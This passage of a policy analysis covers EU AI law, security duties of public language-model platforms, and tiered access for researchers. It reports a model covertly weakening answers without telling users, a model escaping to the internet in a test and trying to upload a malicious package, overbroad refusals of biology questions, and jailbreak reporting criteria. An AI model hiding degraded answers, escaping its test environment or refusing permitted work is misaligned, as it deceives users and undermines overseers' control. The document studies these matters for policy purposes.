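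The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed several parts of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and generated content; fines for model providers |
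| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for certain sexual images; marking of output from systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

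The ban that began on 2 December 2026 covers non-consensual sexual images, video and audio of real people, and child sexual abuse material. It also applies to general image models if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Parliament and Council cite filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. An operator that adds an image model to its chatbot therefore has a legal duty to prevent this abuse. A text-only service has no comparable duty for phishing emails or malware.

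Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so two universities that break the same rule may face different consequences.

### How far the research exclusions reach

The Act excludes AI systems and models built and put into use only for scientific research and development. If the sociologist builds a voice assistant only to study whether people can tell it from a human, she doesn't have to tell participants that it is an AI, according to the European Commission, although research ethics and data protection law still apply. If she later offers it to her university's applicants, the exclusion no longer applies.

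A general chat service is much harder to exclude from the AI Act on research grounds. Researchers also use it for grant applications and emails, and its models were not developed only for science. An operator that admitted only researchers and allowed only scientific use could argue that it had built the service solely for research. It would lose this argument once it admitted small firms or public bodies with other aims.

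A second exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. FedLLM's early adopters already use it for their work, so calling it a pilot would probably not qualify it for this exclusion. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Interoperable Europe reports that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exclusions.

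### Security duties for high-risk systems and the most capable models

The Act's strictest security rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and not to ordinary chat services. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against manipulated training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks that extract confidential data. Providers and deployers must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

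These rules can affect a public platform even if its operator did not intend a high-risk use. If a university used a platform's general model to mark exams, the university would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider of the AI system would then have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

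Developers of the most capable models have separate duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. An open-source licence doesn't remove these duties. They apply to the developer, so these rules don't require an operator that runs an unchanged copy to test it again or put a guard model in front of it.

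### Which organisations NIS2 covers

The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) deals with ordinary security work. It requires risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supply chain security, access control and prompt treatment of vulnerabilities. It generally covers organisations in listed sectors that have at least 50 employees or exceed €10 million in both annual turnover and balance sheet total. AI is not one of these sectors, but an operator may belong to another:

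| Category | Main condition | Position of public operators |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or data centre provider | Offers shared computing on demand, or data centre services | Plausible for national computing centres |
| Research organisation | Mainly does applied research for commercial use | Possible for applied research institutes; excludes educational institutions |
| Public administration | Can take certain decisions that affect people's or firms' cross-border rights | Unlikely for a computing centre |
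| Educational institution | The member state has chosen to include it | Differs by country |

Language model services fit the description of a cloud service fairly well, since many users share computing power that grows with demand. However, the Directive defines a digital service as one "normally provided for remuneration". An operator could argue that this excludes a free service for researchers, while an authority could reply that companies normally charge for the same service. The operator's argument would be weaker if its centre also sold cloud services.

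Universities' duties are the least certain, because the Directive allows but does not require member states to include them, "in particular where they carry out critical research activities". In FedLLM, a Czech university and a Hungarian research institute could therefore have different duties for the same service. Member states had to adopt their national laws by 17 October 2024, but Germany's took effect only in December 2025. Each operator has to check its own country's law, including whether it requires registration.

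### The rules for EU institutions

Regulation 2023/2841 sets similar rules for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. They had to set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks by 8 April 2025, complete a first assessment by 8 July 2025, take security measures by 8 September 2025 and adopt a cybersecurity plan by 8 January 2026. The European Commission must therefore include GPT@EC and the EOSC EU Node in this work. The EDPS supervises the institutions' AI systems under the AI Act.

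EuroHPC JU is an EU body, so the Regulation covers it too. The Regulation does not cover the national centres that host EuroHPC JU's supercomputers, and EU funding alone does not bring projects such as AI4EOSC and DeployAI under it.

### What suppliers of gateway software must do

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to companies that supply software commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, they must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also keep a list of the software's components and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The default master key that Wiz found on exposed LiteLLM installations would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for secure default settings.

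Free open-source software is exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise edition, so the Act should cover at least that edition. The serving engine vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which probably counts as an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities cannot fine them under the Act.

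The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026, almost six weeks before the poisoned LiteLLM release of 21 October. Malicious code in a product counts as a severe incident. If the Act covered that release, the company had to send a first warning within 24 hours of noticing the malicious code, by about 13:00 UTC on 22 October. It also had to inform affected users.

An operator that only runs such software for its users is not a manufacturer under this Act. The operator benefits from the supplier's duties but remains responsible for installing the updates.

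### Reporting deadlines

The deadlines normally run from the moment an organisation becomes aware of the incident:

| Law | Who must report what | First reports | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR; Regulation 2018/1725 for EU institutions | Controllers: personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, to the data protection authority or the EDPS | Tell affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
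| NIS2 | Covered organisations: significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | Final report one month after the notification |
| Regulation 2023/2841 | EU institutions: significant incidents | Warning to CERT-EU in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | Final report one month after the notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: vulnerabilities under active attack | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | Final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
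| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | Final report one month after the notification |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents, in practice from December 2027 | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Investigate and correct the problem |
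| AI Act, most capable models | Model providers: serious incidents | Without undue delay | Report possible corrective measures |

Under the GDPR, a processor must inform the controller of a data breach without undue delay, but has no 72-hour deadline of its own. If an intruder copies the sociologist's transcript from a server in Hungary, her university may depend on EGI to report it, and EGI may be waiting to hear from the Hungarian site.

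One incident can require several reports. An operator that falls under NIS2 and discovers a theft of personal data at 17:00 on a Friday must warn the cybersecurity authority by 17:00 on Saturday and report separately to the data protection authority under the GDPR by Monday afternoon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting that reporting duty to high-risk breaches.

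The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches of the most capable models, including theft of their parameters, as serious incidents. Copying a model that anyone can download would hardly qualify. If an intruder reads prompts on a platform that hosts such a model, other reporting duties may apply, but normally not the duty to report serious incidents.

### What technical standards add

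These laws mostly require "appropriate" measures, and standards help define what that means. EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and separate the tasks of developers from those of the organisations that run the systems.

Several requirements match weaknesses of public platforms. Operators must tell users where and how their data is used and stored, and who can access that data. They must also log system and user actions to help investigate incidents. Developers that offer an API must protect it, for example by limiting how often users can send requests. Developers should also publish hashes of model files so that others can check their copies.

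The standard is voluntary, and following it does not prove compliance with the AI Act. It also leaves many decisions to the operator, such as whether the required logs of user actions include the text of prompts. Users would still learn far more from a published account of how an operator meets each requirement than from the word "secure".

*Harmonised standards* have more legal weight. If a provider follows one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the first such standard for the Act came out in October 2026. It covers quality management by AI system providers, which is a legal duty only for high-risk systems. The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. An ordinary chat service therefore cannot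 yet use a harmonised AI Act standard to show that its cybersecurity is adequate.

### What no law clearly requires

The largest gap is in the rules on misuse of text models. No provision of the AI Act clearly requires an operator to run a guard model, count suspicious requests per account or suspend someone who writes phishing emails. If a user with a valid account sends 20,000 fraudulent messages, the operator may have no duty to report it, because nobody has broken into its systems or exposed its users' data. The operator may still have to answer questions from the police.

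Confidential material that isn't personal data has weak protection too. If an intruder copies a small company's source code from a platform not covered by NIS2, the GDPR requires the operator to report the theft only if the code contains personal data. Otherwise, whether the company hears about it may depend on the terms of use.

None of these laws specifically requires separate prefix caches, expiring API keys or a waiting period before gateway updates. After a breach, a data protection authority could decide that one of these measures had been necessary to protect personal data. An operator with little money may be tempted to wait for such a decision, since each measure uses computing power or staff time, or reduces convenience.

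The GDPR requires operators to tell people how long they keep personal data, or how they decide this, and who receives the data. It doesn't require them to publish their gateway version, cache settings or security test results. Users who need this information have to ask for it, and the operator of a free platform with standard terms may refuse to put the answers in a contract.

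## Openness for researchers and protection against abuse

No EU law clearly requires an operator to filter what people ask a text model, so each operator decides how strictly to filter. Strict filtering mostly burdens honest researchers, because they send nearly all the requests.

### What controls cost researchers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms so that people in other fields could use the model while it refined the classifier. An August update cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests, which mainly benefited students, patients and doctors. Professional researchers gained the least, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design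 still go to a weaker model. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI models without notifying the user, whereas a refusal would at least have shown researchers that something was missing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, the company made the restriction visible. Willison reproduces its explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. These are real engineering advantages, but hidden restrictions make measurements unreliable. A team comparing how well two models write training code could publish a wrong result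 and have no way of noticing.

Sipos and colleagues warn that ordinary updates do similar damage by accident. A public operator can do better than a company here because it can keep the old weights and reload them when somebody needs to check a result. It would also have to record changes to its guard model, since a new filter can change a study's results even if the language model stays the same.

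Monitoring worries users who have confidential data or intellectual property to protect. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) draws on ten interviews in Poland, with five startups, four supporting organisations and the host of one AI Factory. Six of the ten raised concerns about the security of their intellectual property, and three wanted a separation between users that would withstand an outside audit. One startup attributed up to 95% of its value to the data it had collected and labelled, and had bought its own machines, mainly to save money but also to protect that data. The Polish factories were not yet running, so the interviewees described expectations rather than experience, and most wanted computing time for training models. Still, a company that hesitates to put its data on a shared machine is unlikely to be more comfortable with a reviewer who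 can read its flagged prompts.

Five of the ten also saw bureaucracy as a barrier. One startup wanted a decision within two to four weeks. That wait is reasonable for a computing grant but far too long for a chat service. Cyfronet, the Kraków centre behind the GAIA AI Factory, openly accepts that customers who want instant access will use the commercial cloud instead. If the operator of a language model service did the same, those customers' text would also go to the commercial cloud.

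Rules that tie access to an employer, like those of the EOSC EU Node, shut out independent researchers. Rules based on nationality are worse, and hard to apply. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A European platform would have the same difficulty, because a federated login normally conveys a person's affiliation but not their citizenship.

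### Why some researchers need unfiltered models

Security specialists often have to build an attack to test whether a repair works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses to produce a working demonstration of the flaw and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. That program finds out-of-date software but doesn't show whether the patched server resists the attack.

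Safety researchers have a different problem because refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random. It would score about 40 on a test. A criminal who removes the refusals would have a model that scores 80, so an operator needs to know that figure before deciding what to host. Developers of guard models also need many harmful prompts and answers as training data, and a model that refuses to write them is of little use.

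An "unfiltered" model can be one that runs without a separate guard model or one without its trained refusals. Most researchers need only the first. A malware analyst or a scholar of hate speech can usually work with a normal model once the operator switches off the guard model. Measuring what the most dangerous users could do with a model requires a version without its trained refusals, and far fewer people have a good reason to request that.

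### Protecting people who test in good faith

In its terms, AI-on-Demand asks anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it privately, but it also forbids users to bypass safeguards. A researcher therefore has to break the terms to find out whether a filter can be tricked, and she risks losing her account and all the work stored in it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules. They would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts, with independent bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualifies. Any abuser could claim to be a researcher, so the protection would have to depend on what people do. It would cover those who, for example, attack only their own accounts, stop as soon as they see somebody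 else's data, and report a flaw before they publish it, but not someone who sends twenty thousand emails to strangers.

An operator can make such promises only for itself. It cannot bind a prosecutor or, in a federation, the other sites, so a test that starts at a Czech university and reaches a Hungarian server needs consent from both sites. The preamble to the NIS2 Directive encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities if they meet set conditions, but researchers elsewhere may have no such protection. An operator also cannot permit a test that is itself a crime, such as generating abusive images of children to see whether the filter works.

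Anthropic opened a channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes. Its announcement mentions no legal protection, but it proposes ranking reports by how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. A public operator could use the same criteria.

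Events that month showed why the ranking matters. The US order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can check it because the models it used are available. The report of an apparently minor trick had contributed to a worldwide shutdown of more than two weeks, which may make other researchers hesitate to report what they find.

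### Open, tiered or restricted

Nathan Lambert (natolambert), who works on open models, argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that scientific ideas become accepted when many independent people evaluate them, which cannot happen if a few companies keep the best tools to themselves. He wants academics and nonprofit staff to get models without the safeguards. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its top model for AI research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same, according to Goldman. The Amazon episode also supports openness, because if weaker models could do everything in the report, the shutdown deprived everyone else of a great deal while withholding almost nothing from attackers.

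The case for restriction is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could kill many people and nobody could undo it. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could find nowhere else. It is hard to tell from a question whether the person asking it means harm, because legitimate research also involves dangerous substances. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. An attacker can also divide a project into dozens of harmless-looking tasks, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out. Identity checks offer weak protection, since a state weapons programme employs real scientists with university accounts. The inconvenience to a few thousand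 toxicologists looks small compared with the risk of a biological attack.

This argument holds only if the dangerous ability is unavailable elsewhere. For hacking, that stopped being true within six months of Mythos 5's release, when the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's network test. The restriction still had some value, since six months may be enough to repair a lot of software. The test didn't measure abilities in biology.

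Tiered access gives some users fewer restrictions than others, because the same question can be harmless from one person and alarming from another. A reviewer who knows that a user runs a poison control laboratory can switch off the part of the filter that keeps interrupting her work and leave it on for strangers. Most users never fill in a form, because only those who want more access have to explain why. The drawbacks are some bureaucracy and a small number of accounts that attackers have more reason to steal.

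For a public platform, tiers seem the best of the three options for most subjects. Complete openness makes no exception for the few requests where one answer could do serious harm, and general restriction would defeat the purpose of paying for the service. But tiers are worth the effort only if controls on a hosted open-weight model have some effect.

### What free hosting adds to a download

The main argument against such controls is that anyone can download the model and run it without them. This is true for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop with no filter, log or quota.

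Kimi K3, which FedLLM offers, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they alone need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Conversations in progress also need memory, and servers often contain eight GPUs, so an operator might well use three servers with 24 GPUs in total. At €2 per GPU per hour, renting them would cost about €35,000 a month. The model can also run from ordinary memory or disk, but at a fraction of the speed. Nearly everyone who wants to use Kimi K3 at a practical speed would need more than the download, so a free service does add access.

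A free public platform may add little to what an abuser can already do, because companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, so there is no need to rent a whole machine. At an assumed price of €2 per million tokens, 20,000 fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each would cost €20. A free platform would save the fraudster that amount, but a small model on their own computer could probably write the emails just as well. Paying does leave a trace, and a commercial host may have its own checks, but abusers can avoid both by using stolen keys or illegal resellers.

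Free access saves an attacker substantial money when a job needs a very capable model for a long time. An agent that searches software for flaws might use 2 billion tokens, because it sends its growing history back to the model at every step. That would cost €4,000 on a commercial service and nothing on a free service without limits. With a quota of 2 million tokens a day, the same job would take 1,000 days and save the attacker €4 a day.

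The argument for openness fails for the largest models but is nearly right about ordinary fraud. A quota removes most of the advantage that free hosting gives an abuser and barely affects a normal researcher. A content filter matters most for short, dangerous questions, but even there it prevents little if a commercial host will answer the same question for a cent. The operator may still decide that its publicly funded machines should not answer such questions.

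The need for 18 GPUs is also an obstacle for honest users. If an operator refuses to answer a toxicologist's questions, she cannot realistically download the free weights and run the model herself.

### How tiered access works at OpenAI

OpenAI already had access tiers for cybersecurity work when it added a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Everyone can use the standard model. Defenders vetted by the company get fewer refusals when they review code, analyse malware or test fixes, but their model still refuses to help steal credentials or attack other people's systems. A smaller group of partners can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on systems. In OpenAI's example, the standard model refuses to write a demonstration exploit for React. The vetted defenders' model writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a named website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it.

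OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and doesn't intend it to be much better at hacking. A public operator could likewise offer everyone the same model and vary only the filters, avoiding the cost of running a separate model for each tier. OpenAI also requires individuals with the most permissive access to use a phishing-resistant login, which is sensible because their accounts are especially attractive to thieves.

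OpenAI wants to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A bank's security team can quickly answer all three questions. Dozens of European companies had early access to GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the bank BBVA, according to Raconteur. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software has no client to authorise the work and no legal department to prepare the paperwork. OpenAI partly makes up for this by offering selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to its security tool.

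OpenAI decides who is admitted to the programme, and its announcement describes no appeal. According to the standard model's warning, users who think it is mistaken can rephrase the request or apply to the programme. Public platforms have not settled how to decide on access either. Interface leaves open who should choose between startups, and on what basis, if demand for the AI Factories exceeds their capacity. It recommends that the factories publish minimum standards for access times, separation of users and incident response before they open to companies.

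### When the provider decides

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 as too dangerous for the public and reserved it for selected partners, so even the EU had to wait for the company's permission. By May the EU was pressing for access. OpenAI, a competitor, saw an opportunity and offered the European Commission its own new cybersecurity model, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI. He promised to open defensive tools to European policymakers, institutions and businesses, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026).

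Anthropic agreed in June to give the EU the successor model, Mythos 5, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The US order followed, and when the US government began to relax it, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos, as Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months from the model's release to selected partners. The US order accounts for less than three weeks of that delay.

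By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA could not use it, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that access to the older version was still useful because ENISA no longer had to rely only on the developer's assessment. There was good reason to check that assessment, since an evaluation Anthropic published at about the same time showed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet in a badly configured test and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI.

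ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But OpenAI's offer was also voluntary, and both companies answer to the US government. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Dealing with both companies protects the EU if one of them refuses access, but hardly at all if the US government restricts it.

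BDM links ENISA's tests to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out what developers must do. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access to do so. Neither article entitles a European hospital or university to use the model. An open-weight model is therefore the better choice for a public platform's top tier.

### One platform in three tiers

Suppose a platform with 2,000 users runs Kimi K3 on its own machines. Its operator could arrange access like this:

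| | Open | Specialist | Test project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | The sociologist | A toxicologist or malware analyst | A team measuring what the model can do without safeguards |
| Identity check | Federated login, or a confirmed email address and a second factor | Login with a second factor, a short description of the work and one referee | The same for every member, plus a written plan and a responsible institution or sponsor |
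| Filters | Guard model on for all subjects | Guard model off for the approved subject only | No guard model; refusals removed if the plan requires it; no web access or tools |
| Logging | Account, time and token counts for six months; text only after an alert, for 30 days | The same, but questions on the approved subject raise no alert | All text, encrypted, until 90 days after the project ends |
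| Daily quota | 500,000 tokens | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens per project, for up to three months |
| Decision | Immediate | Five working days | Four weeks |

The sociologist would never notice the tiers, because an hour of interview is roughly 12,000 tokens and she could send about 40 transcripts a day. The toxicologist has to wait a week once, then can ask about lethal doses without interruption, although the filter still checks any request for malware. Her referee could be a former co-author or a journal editor, so independent scholars can also get access, and nationality plays no part.

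The test team gives up the most privacy. Without a guard model, there are no alerts to select what to log, so the operator has to save everything or nothing. The loss of privacy is easier to accept because the team's prompts are mostly test questions, not unpublished findings. Opening the log requires two people, one of whom should come from outside the operator. A group that wants neither filters nor logs can run a smaller model on its own hardware. The test team's API keys should work only from its own network, because a thief would value them more than any others on the platform.

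The reviews would take little staff time if few people needed them. Reviewing 180 specialists for half an hour each and 20 test projects for six hours each would take 210 hours a year, a little over five weeks of one person's time. As with flagged prompts, a specialist from another institution could advise the operator's engineers, and a different one could hear appeals within ten working days. Rejected applicants would keep their open access. If the operator also published how many applications it accepts from large institutions, small ones and individuals, everyone could see whether the tiers had come to favour large laboratories.

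These measures would not stop a qualified scientist with a good referee and bad intentions. The advocates of restriction therefore have the better argument when it comes to work on making pathogens more dangerous. A small operator cannot judge such a project, and a mistake could kill people. The operator should keep the filter on for that subject in every tier, at least until a competent body has measured how much Kimi K3 could help with such work.
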